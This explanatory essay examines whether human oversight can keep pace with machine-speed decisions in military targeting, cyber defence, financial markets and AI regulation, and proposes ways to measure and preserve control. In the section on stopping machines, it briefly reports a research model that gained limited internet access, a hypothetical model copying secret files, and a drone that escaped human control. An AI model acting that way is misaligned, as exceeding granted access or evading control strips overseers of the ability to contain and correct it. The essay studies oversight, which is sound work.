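*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds AI targeting systems, so the hearing tested the critics' arguments better than those of commanders.

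Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official who was one of the witnesses, told Newsweek that officers have very little time to review each target. He also warned that a flaw in the software can cause unusually large problems because so much of the analysis depends on it. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the US National Security Council, argues that by the time a decision reaches a person, the machine has already influenced it, according to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article.

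The same summary describes a case that supports Rosen's concern. According to CNN, AI-generated intelligence led US officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after moving forces into position to compel an inspection. People still had enough control to stop the operation, but the false report had already brought the United States close to a confrontation with China, even though nobody had asked a machine to choose a target.

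Feldstein also questions whether faster targeting helps to win wars. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected striking 13,000 targets to settle the war, but a weaker argument against the software. The United States also struck huge numbers of targets in Vietnam without winning, long before Maven, and slower strikes on Iran might have achieved even less.

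Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian harm, thinks unchallenged assumptions are a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine is in control. In his experience, civilians often die because nobody questions a false assumption, and AI that copies existing methods can make the same mistake faster. He told Newsweek that checking the answer afterwards matters most. He also pointed out that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that would protect civilians. One such feature could hold back any target whose latest photograph is more than a month old. It might have saved the school at Minab, if the reports about old data are right.

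### What armed forces could measure

The Pentagon could test much of this with records that it has or could easily start keeping. First, it would have to record when it used AI, because otherwise it cannot find out whether AI makes its strikes more or less accurate. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official said Maven had helped to find the targets, and the military later admitted one civilian casualty. But according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), when asked about AI's role, Central Command later said it "did not know".

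The time officers spend examining the evidence in each review, excluding the time needed to find it, would show whether faster staff work leaves more time for judgement. If that time has risen since Maven arrived, Cooper's side has a strong case. If it falls whenever the queue grows, officers are probably reviewing less carefully to keep pace.

Refusal rates mean little unless trainers also plant known errors in exercises, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and count how many of them the officers refuse. Some of these errors should be ones that only an outside source would reveal, because they are the hardest to spot in a clear and consistent proposal.

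Error rates would give the most direct comparison. To measure them, the Pentagon could have a second team slowly re-examine a random sample of the selected targets, using separate sources and without seeing the first team's answers. At half an hour per target, checking 200 targets would take 100 hours, or about a day's work for 13 people. The team could check any non-urgent targets before the strikes, which would prevent some of the mistakes it found.

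A small difference would take many more cases to detect. Researchers would need about 2,300 targets for each method to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence. The campaign against Iran struck more than five times that many targets in a month.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. If the military alone investigated its strikes, both methods might look almost perfect, since it had admitted two deaths in Somalia when Airwars counted at least 71. Outside investigators would need access to the list of strikes and to survivors. Congress could require that access. The House Armed Services Committee already wants to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

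In Wattan's summary, Joe Chapa, who studies military ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston and also testified in September, points out that these checks would slow down a system that armed forces bought for its speed. But not every target needs them. A missile launcher about to fire may justify a decision in 45 seconds, while a building that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually wait until someone has looked at a recent photograph.

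## Must judgement pass to machines?

Checking a recent photograph before a strike takes time, and some people argue that armed forces, companies and governments will soon be unable to spare it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Decisions that need judgement are arriving faster and faster.
2. The number that people can make per minute cannot rise to match.
3. People with more decisions than they can handle either delay dangerously or approve without judging.
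4. Machines decide well enough at the speed required.
5. Nobody can reduce the number of decisions, or gain more time for them, at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true, judgement has to pass to machines, but they can be true of one job and false of another. They are a fairly good description of defending a ship against missiles, but a rather poor one of choosing a building to bomb.

### Losing to a faster rival

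The argument for letting machines decide is strongest when there is a rival. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes combat as a cycle in which each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. AI can make the first two steps almost instant, but if a person decides, the cycle can go no faster than that person. A rival that lets a machine decide will act sooner, so even a country that would like to slow down may feel unable to do so alone. The piece limits this claim to contests where speed is decisive, and would leave most planning, intelligence and logistics to people.

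How much human approval slows a decision cycle depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. Suppose approval takes 60 seconds. If an aircraft needs two hours to reach its target, approval makes the cycle less than 1% longer. If two programs are competing for control of a computer network and each cycle otherwise takes ten seconds, approval makes it seven times as long.

Where speed does give an advantage, two rival countries may each face the choice in this table. The scores are invented and show how well one country does.

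| | Rival keeps a person | Rival removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps a person | 3 | 1 |
| Country removes the person | 4 | 2 |

Removing the person gains the country a point whatever the rival does. But if both countries do this, each ends up with 2 points instead of 3, so both would gain from an agreement to keep people in place. The scores also leave out the harm a country might suffer from its own machine's mistakes. If that harm averages more than one point, the country should keep the person even if its rival does not.

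Such agreements are hard to check, because outsiders cannot see whether a person approved a launch, and a software update can remove the approval overnight. Closer monitoring between governments may not help. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* cites a model in which teams racing to build a powerful AI skimp on safety, and take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got. Governments could more easily verify limits on things they can count, such as interceptors in orbit.

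### A "singularity" on the battlefield

Writers who make the rivalry argument often point to China. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) studied Chinese-language writing on AI and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Some PLA thinkers expected warfare to reach a "singularity", at which the human mind could no longer keep pace with combat. They thought commanders would then be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in individual decisions.

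Kania thought China's PLA was unlikely to move towards full autonomy soon, partly because its leaders like to keep control at the top. She also doubted that its officers agreed on the question. The leaders' distrust of subordinates might make them reluctant to delegate to machines, or it might make machines attractive as a way around unreliable people.

Other surveys of Chinese writing have similar findings. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that most writers expected humans to remain in command, especially of strategy, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that many experts were uneasy about using untrustworthy AI in war.

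In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) write that an advanced AI will deter enemies much less if commanders refuse to let it fire, but that letting it fire hands decisions about life and death to a machine. They leave open whether people should be in the loop, though they insist that AI remain under human control.

The newspaper articles are poor evidence that China has decided to do without people, though they are not orders and secret plans may differ. Kania also found that the PLA was following American programmes closely and feared falling behind. If each country treats the other's speculation as a plan, both may speed up before either has decided to.

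There may be time to avoid this. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's study, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expects the pursuit of speed to push people out of the loop eventually, but over decades.

### The shrinking time to repair software

The Cipher Brief piece starts with cyber-defence, where attacks already run at machine speed and a mistake usually damages computers rather than killing people. Once a software flaw becomes public, attackers can use it against anyone who has not installed the patch that fixes it. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* measures the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack.

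| Year of flaw | Flaws counted | Median time to first attack | Attacked on or before the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54% |
| 2026, to May | 44 | 0 days | 68% |

These figures cover only the roughly 1.5% of published flaws that attackers are known to have used. They also exaggerate the trend, because nobody can yet count a 2025 flaw that attackers will first use in 2030. Suppose attackers' behaviour never changed, and that out of every 100 flaws they eventually used, they used 20 on the day of publication and another 10 in each of the next eight years. A researcher studying these flaws after eight years would find all 100, with a median of three years between publication and first use. After one year, the researcher would find only 30, with a median of zero and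 67% attacked on the first day.

This effect does not explain everything. Attacks on or before the day of publication come to light fairly quickly, and the percentages imply that they rose from about 153 for flaws from 2022 to about 261 for flaws from 2025. But the total number of published flaws also rose. The dates are also doubtful. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the site uses the date on which a flaw got its official identifier, although the flaw may have been public earlier, so an attack that came after disclosure can seem to have come before it. For 2024, the site counted 320 such early attacks, while the database that Jericho works on listed 89.

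A count by the security company VulnCheck largely avoids the cut-off problem because it groups flaws by the year of the first known attack, however old they are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that the share attacked on or before the day their identifier was published rose from 24% to almost 30%, a real but much gentler increase.

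By August 2026, the Clock's average time to exploit for the year had fallen to minus 23 hours. Leaving out later attacks can make the average negative, though Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, wrongly argues that this could only pull it towards zero. If attackers use one flaw ten days before publication and another 100 days after, the average is 45 days, but anyone who calculates it before the second attack gets minus ten days.

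Google's own series also fell below zero, from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. So attackers are probably getting faster, though nobody knows by how much.

A negative time weakens the case for removing the human reviewer. If attackers strike a week before a patch exists, approving the patch instantly doesn't help, so defenders have to find the flaw first or limit the damage in advance. Even when a patch exists, approval may be a small part of the delay. Gerlach puts the median time to test and install a patch at about 20 days. If a person spends an hour of that on approval, removing the person saves 0.2% of the time.

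Speed matters more once an intruder is inside a network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminals who break into a network and hand access to another group, which may then hold the data to ransom. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Nobody can investigate an alarm in 22 seconds, but a program can disconnect the infected computer, and a person can reconnect it later. Kutscher adds that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and organisational failures, not from AI.

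Hurried repairs can also cause failures. In November 2026, an internal network at the US National Security Agency failed. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patches meant to fix a flaw that AI had found, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), while the agency cited routine maintenance. Several companies had failures in the same week, and KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that officials found no evidence of a link. But Senator Mark Warner, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026), said that AI was creating enormous pressure to patch flaws immediately and often all at once. Installing a patch on 1% of computers first would reveal many faults, but it would leave the other 99% exposed for longer.

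### Who sets the pace

Judgement rates are rising in some jobs because somebody chose to raise them. The software company whose reviewers fell behind had told its developers to double their output, and American and Israeli commanders chose much of the pace of their campaign against Iran. Whoever ordered more proposals could order fewer, or pay for more reviewers. A ship's crew under missile attack can't slow the pace, because the enemy decides how many missiles to fire.

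When people are too overloaded to examine every proposal, an organisation can let the unexamined ones expire. People then do not have to choose between a dangerous delay and approving something they have not examined. An unexamined code change stays out of the program, and an unexamined strike does not happen. This reduces output and sometimes loses opportunities, but it is safe wherever doing nothing is safe. It would not help when two airliners are converging, because doing nothing could let them collide.

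### Making human judgement go further

People cannot think much faster than they used to, but machines can help them. An essay in War on the Rocks agrees that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed, and proposes using AI to improve the oversight too. A program could look up similar past cases, warn that a strike might offend an ally, or generate objections to every recommendation. If this let an officer find in 30 seconds an objection that used to take five minutes, the officer could check ten times as many recommendations just as carefully.

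The helper may share the faults of the machine it checks. If both use the same outdated map, both will mistake a school for a barracks. The essay also concedes that AI can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saves. Experiments on helping people rely on AI sensibly have had mixed results, so an armed force would have to test such a helper with planted errors before relying on it.

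People can also judge a sample of the machine's decisions. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewers can examine 200 properly. If 1% are wrong, the reviewers will find about two of the day's 100 errors. They will miss the other 98, but if the error rate jumps to 5%, they will find about ten and know by evening that something has changed. Sampling therefore suits decisions that people can reverse, such as removing posts from a website. It is much worse at catching rare disasters. If one decision a day is catastrophic, the reviewers will take about 50 days on average to find one.

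People can also judge a policy that covers thousands of cases. This works well if the same things matter in every case, but cases that need judgement often differ in what matters. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical commander whom an army could lawfully kill but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire and is about to disappear. A general rule about commanders would not account for the ceasefire talks unless the rule's writers had thought of them. They could program the machine to refer unusual cases to a person, but it would have to detect those cases.

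### Good averages and shared mistakes

A machine can be more accurate than people on average and still be more dangerous. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospitals, each has a human guard who can shut down its network to stop an attack. Each guard does this by mistake one day in 100, independently of the others, so about ten hospitals are offline on a typical day. The hospitals replace the guards with copies of one program, which makes the mistake one day in 1,000, but everywhere at once. The average number of hospitals offline falls from ten a day to one. About every three years, however, all 1,000 go offline together, and no hospital can send patients to another.

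Financial markets have had milder cases. Sandberg describes how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. Fast traders had no time to check the news, and once prices were moving, a trader who knew the tweet was about a past war could still lose money by ignoring everyone else's reaction.

A machine's accuracy also depends on where it works. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may succeed at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. In a city, for example, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

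Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when he authorised fire on the wrong location and two of his men were wounded. Reports from snipers and machine-gunners had seemed consistent with radio intercepts. He believes AI that pointed out contradictions might have helped. His experience supports using AI to question a decision. It gives less support to his claim that machines can never judge such scenes, because that depends on what machines will learn to do, and his case shows that skilled people can make serious mistakes.

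### Five seconds in the flash crash

Markets have tested one way of gaining time more than any other industry has. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the two US market regulators, reconstructs the crash. The contracts in the timeline are E-minis, which track the S&P 500 share index.

| New York time | What happened |
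|---|---|
| 14:32 | An investment firm starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that ignores price |
| 14:41 to 14:45:27 | The contract's price falls by more than 5% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and end up holding only about 200 more |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange's computers automatically pause trading in the contract |
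| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
| 14:40 to 15:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones |

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong, but it stopped the programs from reacting to one another and gave buyers a chance to put in orders. We cannot be sure the price would have kept falling without it. The pause also covered only the contract, and some individual shares went on to trade at a cent. Unlike a missile strike, trades can be reversed, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme ones.

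Regulators then introduced automatic pauses, or *circuit breakers*, for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many of the funds held shares that had also stopped trading, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and pauses that were sensible individually made the whole market harder to understand.

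China's experience was worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 7 January the market fell 5%, paused, reopened and reached 7% within minutes. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the second limit locked them in. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how such a limit can make a falling price more likely to reach it.

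The American limits for the whole market are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the market reached the 7% limit on four days but never the 13% limit. The exchanges reviewed the pauses and concluded that they had worked as intended, although the exchanges were judging their own system. Overall, the evidence favours pauses with widely spaced limits, but these pauses stop investors from selling when they most want to.

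A circuit breaker also needs a good measure of trouble. Sandberg points out that a breaker with a poor measure will stop the market for no reason or miss the trouble, and that a breaker that misses trouble can make people feel safer than they are. Outside markets, a pause works only if everyone involved has to obey it, as traders do when an exchange stops trading. If a country pauses its own defences, its enemy can still attack.

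### Permission in advance and small first steps

When nobody can pause an attack, people can still decide beforehand what a machine may do about it. Sandberg calls these prepared responses "cached" actions. They work best if the machine can measure the conditions reliably and a mistake would do little harm. For example, a company might let a program disconnect any laptop that starts scrambling hundreds of files a minute. If the program is wrong, an employee loses an hour's work, but the same permission would be reckless for a computer that controls a ventilator.

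Limiting the total number of automatic disconnections helps contain a mistake that affects many laptops at once. The company could let the program disconnect up to 20 laptops an hour and then require it to ask. A faulty update would then cut off 20 employees instead of 10,000. But if a real attack spread to hundreds of computers, the program would also have to stop at 20, and the attack could continue while somebody decided. The company has to choose between these dangers in advance, and an attacker who learns the limit can exploit it.

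With *graded escalation*, the machine takes the mildest useful step immediately and leaves drastic steps to people. A program might block one connection within a second and disconnect a computer within a minute, while managers take half an hour to decide whether to shut down a factory. TCAS similarly alerts pilots to look for traffic before instructing them to climb.

This fails if the mild step does no good, as when a missile is seconds away. In a confrontation between armed forces, the enemy may also mistake a small precaution for preparation to attack. The steps also have to be separate. If Hawley is right about the second Patriot shooting in 2003, an officer meant only to ready the launchers, but because the system was in automatic mode, doing so fired a missile.

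### Stopping a machine quickly

A machine can work without waiting for approval as long as people can stop it quickly when something goes wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

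The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude the time people take to notice the problem. Suppose a model is copying secret files at 100 megabytes a second. It copies 3.5 gigabytes during those 35 seconds. If people take ten minutes to notice, it has already copied another 60 gigabytes. Cutting the stop from 35 seconds to one would save only about 5% of the total, so faster detection would help far more. Wiener made this point in 1960 when he warned that people need to know when to turn a machine off.

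Physical machines can do harm just as quickly. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat.

Stopping also has to be safe in itself, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight the way a research model can stop mid-sentence. A stop order cannot bring back a missile that is unable to receive orders or a secret that has already reached the internet. False alarms also waste work, and if they are frequent, supervisors may start to hesitate before ordering a stop.

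### What the rules require

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who sets the conditions for automatic fire in advance may satisfy that wording. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior officials' review of a new autonomous weapon if the military need is urgent.

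The directive covers weapons, not software that proposes targets to people. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending it to mission planning, which would bring it closer to systems such as Maven. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 points towards more delegation.

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules for civilian uses. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output, stop it and stay alert to automation bias. When a system identifies somebody from a distance, for example by their face, two people must normally confirm the match separately.

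EU lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could give its staff a stop button and still overload them. The Act does not apply to military systems.

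Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and their current mandate gives them until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. Hehir counts 130 governments in favour of a legally binding agreement, but the talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines in 1997, though the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

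On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the announcement from his office, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A compact could give rivals a place to discuss mutual limits, but it would do little about approval in name only unless it defined control by what people can actually find out, refuse and stop.

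### Redesign or prohibition

People who accept that present oversight is failing disagree about what should replace it. The War on the Rocks essay argues that governments should agree now on which judgements must stay human, and rebuild the rest of the process around AI. It answers the rivalry argument by claiming that restraint is an advantage, because it holds alliances together and keeps voters' support. That may be true over years, but it will not help a crew that loses an engagement in seconds. The essay would also allow the boundary between human and machine judgement to move as machines improve.

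Hehir would make part of the boundary between human and machine judgement permanent. She supports binding rules on human control, and notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaign groups want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. One of her reasons is that machines cannot reliably recognise a child or a surrendering soldier, though better machines might. Her other reason would still apply if they did, because a weapon that recognised people perfectly would also be useful to a government that wanted to murder its opponents.

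For Hehir, showing that machines decide well enough would not settle whether they should be allowed to kill, but by the War on the Rocks essay's argument it would be a strong reason to delegate more. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is acceptable to both sides because missiles have nobody aboard. A crewed fighter over an empty ocean is a harder case. Ramos's test would probably allow a machine to attack it, since there is little nearby to mistake for it, but anyone drafting a ban on targeting people would have to decide whether the weapon's target is the aircraft or the pilot.
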